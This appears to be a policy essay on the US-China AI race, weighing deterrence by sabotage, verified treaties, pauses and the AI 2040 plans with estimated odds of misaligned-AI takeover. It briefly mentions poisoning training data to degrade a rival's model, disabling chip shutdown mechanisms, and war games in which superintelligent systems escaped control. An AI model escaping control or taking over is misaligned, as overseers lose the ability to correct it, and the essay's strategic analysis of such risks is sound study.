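If America got two years ahead and then stopped for six months to check its systems, Chinese intelligence might notice that the largest data centres were doing something different, but would find it hard to tell what. American researchers could be testing their best system for hidden aims or using it to design weapons. Even if Chinese leaders believed in the safety checks, they would know that America might still be eighteen months ahead afterwards, and they can read the passages in Aschenbrenner's essays about disarming a nuclear power.

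China could respond to an American attempt to build a lead by speeding up its own research, stealing the American system or attacking the data centres. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One country tries to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and reacts, and both end up in more danger. Faster Chinese research or theft of the system would also shorten the lead.

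In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that China would have two reasons to attack and disable an American project that was close to superintelligence. America might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and dominate China. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the AI powers are already in it.

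Sabotage could start with hackers or insiders secretly tampering with the training data so that the finished model performed worse than expected. Its developers might not suspect anything, because training runs are unpredictable anyway. If that failed, the attackers could target the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the data centre would be a poor defence. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and an insider could still do the damage. They also point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

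A long lead increases the risk of a Chinese attack in one respect. If America were two years ahead, China would have up to two years in which it was clearly losing and could still strike. With a gap of two months, China would have less time to organise an attack and less reason to, because it might still win. But America could use its better AI to defend itself, so the danger is probably greatest when the lead is long enough to frighten China and America has not yet built good defences.

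The fighting might spread beyond data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which gives both countries another reason to care who controls the island.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will hold both countries back without long negotiations. But each government would have to judge which of its rival's projects had become too dangerous, and much of an intelligence explosion could happen inside data centres that looked ordinary from outside. China could strike too late to stop a dangerous project, or start a war by attacking a harmless one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the scheme needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

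Its inventors want to make the standoff more stable too. They propose that both sides build data centres far from cities, agree in advance how they would escalate, and accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. With inspections and agreed limits, it would already be close to a treaty that each side enforced by threatening sabotage.

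### Would China race anyway?

Aschenbrenner replies that China will make an all-out effort whatever America does. If so, American restraint would not reduce that effort, and America had better be ahead. China is certainly competing, and its companies are less than a year behind. But a government can support its AI companies for years without starting a crash program, and America's actions could affect whether China starts one.

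In the July interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that Chinese leaders do not take the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. That belief gives them little reason to take big risks, but they might change their minds if America announced that it was about to gain a decisive lead. The Soviet hydrogen bomb program is mixed evidence for this, since it was under way before Truman's announcement but may have moved faster because of it.

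Chinese opinion varies. In March 2024, several leading Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That November, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step commits China to slowing down. Chinese officials could easily see proposals like Amodei's, in which American companies slow down together while export controls hold China back, as a way to make the American lead permanent.

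Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from assumptions much like Aschenbrenner's and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. On these assumptions, they argue that a race raises the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. Each country would then prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, if it could trust the other. They call this a trust dilemma and think cooperation is achievable.

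Suppose, for illustration, that a country values winning the race with its AI under control at 100, mutual restraint at 70, a controlled victory by its rival at 10, and a disaster at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and the haste makes a disaster more likely.

| What the country can expect | Disaster 20% likely if one races, 30% if both do | Disaster 50% likely if one races, 60% if both do |
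|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 | 70 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 80 | 50 |
| Both race | about 39 | 22 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 8 | 5 |

In the first column, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the rival to hold back does not remove the reason to race. In the second column, racing is the better choice only if the rival races too, so the country should hold back if it is at least 46 per cent sure that the rival will hold back too. The threat of sabotage can turn the first situation into the second. If racing alone has more than a one-in-eight chance of provoking an attack that leaves the country with nothing, it is worth less than 70.

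Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) proposes cooperation and deterrence to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Only leaders who think the danger is large will find these arguments persuasive. In the example, without any threat of attack, racing alone stops being attractive when the chance of disaster passes 30 per cent. The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier were 5 to 10 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would knowingly accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than fall behind. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

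### Would anyone keep to a treaty?

When two countries each have thousands of nuclear warheads, neither gains much by hiding fifty more. Aschenbrenner thinks AI is different because a small head start could be decisive. If a treaty stopped both countries just short of an intelligence explosion, whichever secretly restarted might be far ahead within months. Each would know this about the other, and so would be tempted to cheat first.

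Hendrycks and colleagues also dismiss a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and that without inspections each side would assume the other was continuing development in secret.

Supporters of an agreement answer that inspectors can watch the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how this would work in *AI 2040*, to which he contributed. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control new supplies. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres by their size and electricity use. Then they would move the chips to licensed sites, where each country's inspectors could monitor the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare.

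Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent and used them all for a secret project, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would remove most of the reward for cheating.

The figure is uncertain because it depends on how many chips a one-year explosion would need. In Parrack's estimates, research speed rises roughly with the square root of the number of chips. If an explosion that used all the world's chips took a year, a secret project with 1.5 per cent of them would take about eight years. But a company with a tenth of the world's chips might also complete one in a year. In that case, the secret project would have about a seventh as many chips as the company and would take only about two and a half years.

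Smuggling makes it harder to count China's chips. Kokotajlo worries that both governments might want a deal, but China couldn't prove where its smuggled chips are because it wouldn't know. The Americans would then suspect a secret AI project. He therefore favors either enforcing export controls properly or repealing them.

A country could also leave the agreement openly and start racing with all its chips. Kokotajlo gives the example of a deal signed when superintelligence is a year away. If data centres are still being built under the deal, superintelligence might be only a month away after four years. That is plausible if computing power keeps doubling every seven months, as it has recently. It would grow more than a hundredfold in four years, which by the square-root rule would shorten a year of research to about five weeks.

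*AI 2040* deals with this by letting each country disable the other's new data centres. The chips could need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. As a cruder safeguard, America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them or force their owners to destroy the chips. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it.

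Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* finds weaknesses in this arrangement. A country might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips. The arrangement also gets complicated when a third power catches up. If China could reach only some of Europe's data centres and America only the rest, America would have to rely on China to destroy its share, and China and Europe could plan an intelligence explosion together. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who cannot see Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres, though Mowshowitz doubts that persuading them would be especially hard if Canada profited.

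Inspecting data centres would help little if researchers found a way to build superintelligence on a few ordinary machines. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks they probably will, and would restrict the publication of AI research. The scenario instead makes almost all research public, although it also tries to slow the search for better algorithms. Alexander expects that even without a sudden discovery, a university's computers could eventually train a dangerous system, and that agreements between countries that distrust each other would then stop working. He thinks a deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. Political agreements may not last even that long, as the nuclear agreement with Iran survived for barely two years.

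Monitoring each other also doesn't settle what either side is allowed to do next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes in detail how to make chip use visible to governments but has no real procedure for making decisions. If American experts considered a new system safe and Chinese experts did not, somebody would have to decide whether to build it.

### How much time each plan could buy

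*AI 2040* compares five ways America might respond to the approach of superintelligence. Its plans are lettered roughly as in Greenblatt's earlier list, except that Plan B now involves sabotage and Plan S is new.

- **Plan A** is a verified agreement with China to slow down. The two countries pause training in the first year while they set up inspections, then continue in the open at a limited pace. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field.
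- **Plan B** slows China by sabotage, so that America has more time for safety.
- **Plan C** spends part of the existing lead.
- **Plan D** is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 per cent of resources for safety.
- **Plan S** halts the development of more capable AI for years, or indefinitely.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, reports Lifland's estimates for most of these plans. The estimates assume that America attempts each plan from early 2029. The second column shows the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over.

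| Plan | Time to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, agreement | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B, physical sabotage | about 3 years | 50% | 8–15% for both kinds |
| B, cyberattacks only | about 2 years | 50% | as above |
| C with domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C, led by one company | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
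| D, race | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

By these estimates, compared with a race, one company using part of its lead gains about five weeks, domestic regulation about six months, and an agreement about five years. So an agreement could provide far more time than any lead America is likely to have. But five extra weeks would hardly raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25 to 40 per cent, so time cannot be the whole reason Plan C does better than Plan D. A company willing to stop would presumably also put more of its staff and chips into safety.

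Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover under Plan C at roughly 70 per cent, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20. All the authors' estimates for Plan A fall between 19 and 30 per cent. If Greenblatt is right, an agreement would do little more than Plan C to prevent a takeover, though it might still prevent a war or a dictatorship.

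The authors have mixed feelings about Plan B, which combines sabotage with a slowdown. It could provide more time than using up the lead, but it could also start a war, and a government might carry out the sabotage and then not slow down. In their story, cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between trusting the AI systems and escalating towards war.

They prefer Plan C to a race but expect the extra months to be too few for hurried safety teams. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily to reduce the risk. It therefore rejects two premises of Aschenbrenner's argument.

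The choice between Plans A and S is closer. The authors think a halt might be better, and it is simpler, so an inexpert government would be less likely to mishandle it. They still prefer Plan A because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. A halt would leave safety researchers with only today's systems to study, so the world might have learned less by the time the race resumed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries first build the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and then perhaps halt until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue without a catastrophe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a halt.

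Plan A is also the option the authors consider least likely. Whether America should still pursue it depends on what would happen if it tried and failed. Suppose a failed attempt used up so much of the lead that America had to race, and its chance of avoiding a takeover fell from 40 per cent to 25. By Lifland's figures, the attempt would be worth making only with at least a 32 per cent chance of success. If failure reduced the chance of avoiding a takeover only to 38 per cent, a 6 per cent chance of success would be enough. Negotiating alongside normal research would use up very little of the lead, while a long pause to encourage the other side could use up a great deal.

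### Who should stop first?

One of the more modest proposals is a joint pause of about a month at the start of the intelligence explosion, to give governments time to agree on rules. If America led by six to eight months, it could pause first and wait for China to respond. If China refused, America would lose a month of its lead. Even this proposal requires some lead, because China might overtake America during the talks if the lead were less than a month.

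Amodei would want any pause to be verifiable and include China. He opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But in a passage that Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

In its reply to Amodei, the AI Futures Project proposes the opposite order. America would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, and would also try to slow China down.

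A pause is more convincing than a speech because it uses up part of the lead. If America stopped for three months and China didn't, America's present lead of six to eight months would shrink to three to five. A government that only wanted dominance would be reluctant to give up that much. But it might announce a pause and continue in secret, so the pause would be more believable if Chinese inspectors could visit the idle data centres. Sakharov expected Stalin's government to dismiss an American halt on the hydrogen bomb, but that halt would have come without inspectors.

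Kokotajlo now thinks *AI 2040* should perhaps have started with regulation inside America. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race does. Kokotajlo agrees that many Americans want strict rules whatever other countries do. He tentatively suggests requiring AI companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent.

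A slowdown of that size lasting a year would shorten America's lead by three to six months if China kept its present pace. Kokotajlo expects the loss to be much smaller because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. If he is right, America could regulate first, see what China does, and negotiate afterwards.

### Does a lead help to get a deal?

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept terms once it sees that it cannot win. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He thinks Chinese leaders might want a deal when they realise that America's advantage in chips will keep it ahead and that superintelligence is only a few years away. They would not want to face an America that had superintelligence when they didn't, even for six months.

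But he thinks America is less likely to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well. The lead therefore makes China more willing to agree and America less willing. The values in the earlier example show how this might affect the terms. Suppose both governments expect America to win a race nine times out of ten, and put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent. Racing is then worth about 82 to America and 17 to China, so America would turn down a deal worth 70 to each. It might accept one worth 84 to itself and 56 to China, which would still leave China far better off than a race would.

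*AI 2040* includes an uneven bargain of this kind. The United States gives up its lead in algorithms by publishing its methods, but the agreement preserves its advantage in chips. According to Hamamoto, the United States gets 35 per cent of the world's AI computing power and robots, China gets 20 per cent, and other countries share the rest. Kokotajlo considers the details negotiable and says that a president who found the terms too generous could ask for more.

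An agreement on uneven terms is easier to reach than to maintain. A country that accepted a small share because it was losing would have a reason to leave when its position improved, as the Soviet Union did when it broke the nuclear testing moratorium. It might also fear that America would use the agreement to get further ahead. Letting China catch up in algorithms reduces that fear, but it also gives away much of the lead that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

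In the scenario's versions of Plans B, C and D, the talks fail because America refuses to let China verify American compliance, and China will not sign without verification. This has little to do with who is ahead, but a longer lead could make the problem worse because America would have more secrets that inspectors might see.

Kokotajlo's group has also run about 100 war games with various players. In quite a few of them, America and China agreed to shut down their AI projects, but usually after a superintelligent system had escaped control. A lead could help governments act sooner by giving America a few months to stop and negotiate without falling behind. But the equipment for checking an agreement would take one or two years to prepare, which is longer than America's current lead, so engineers would have to start on it well before the talks.
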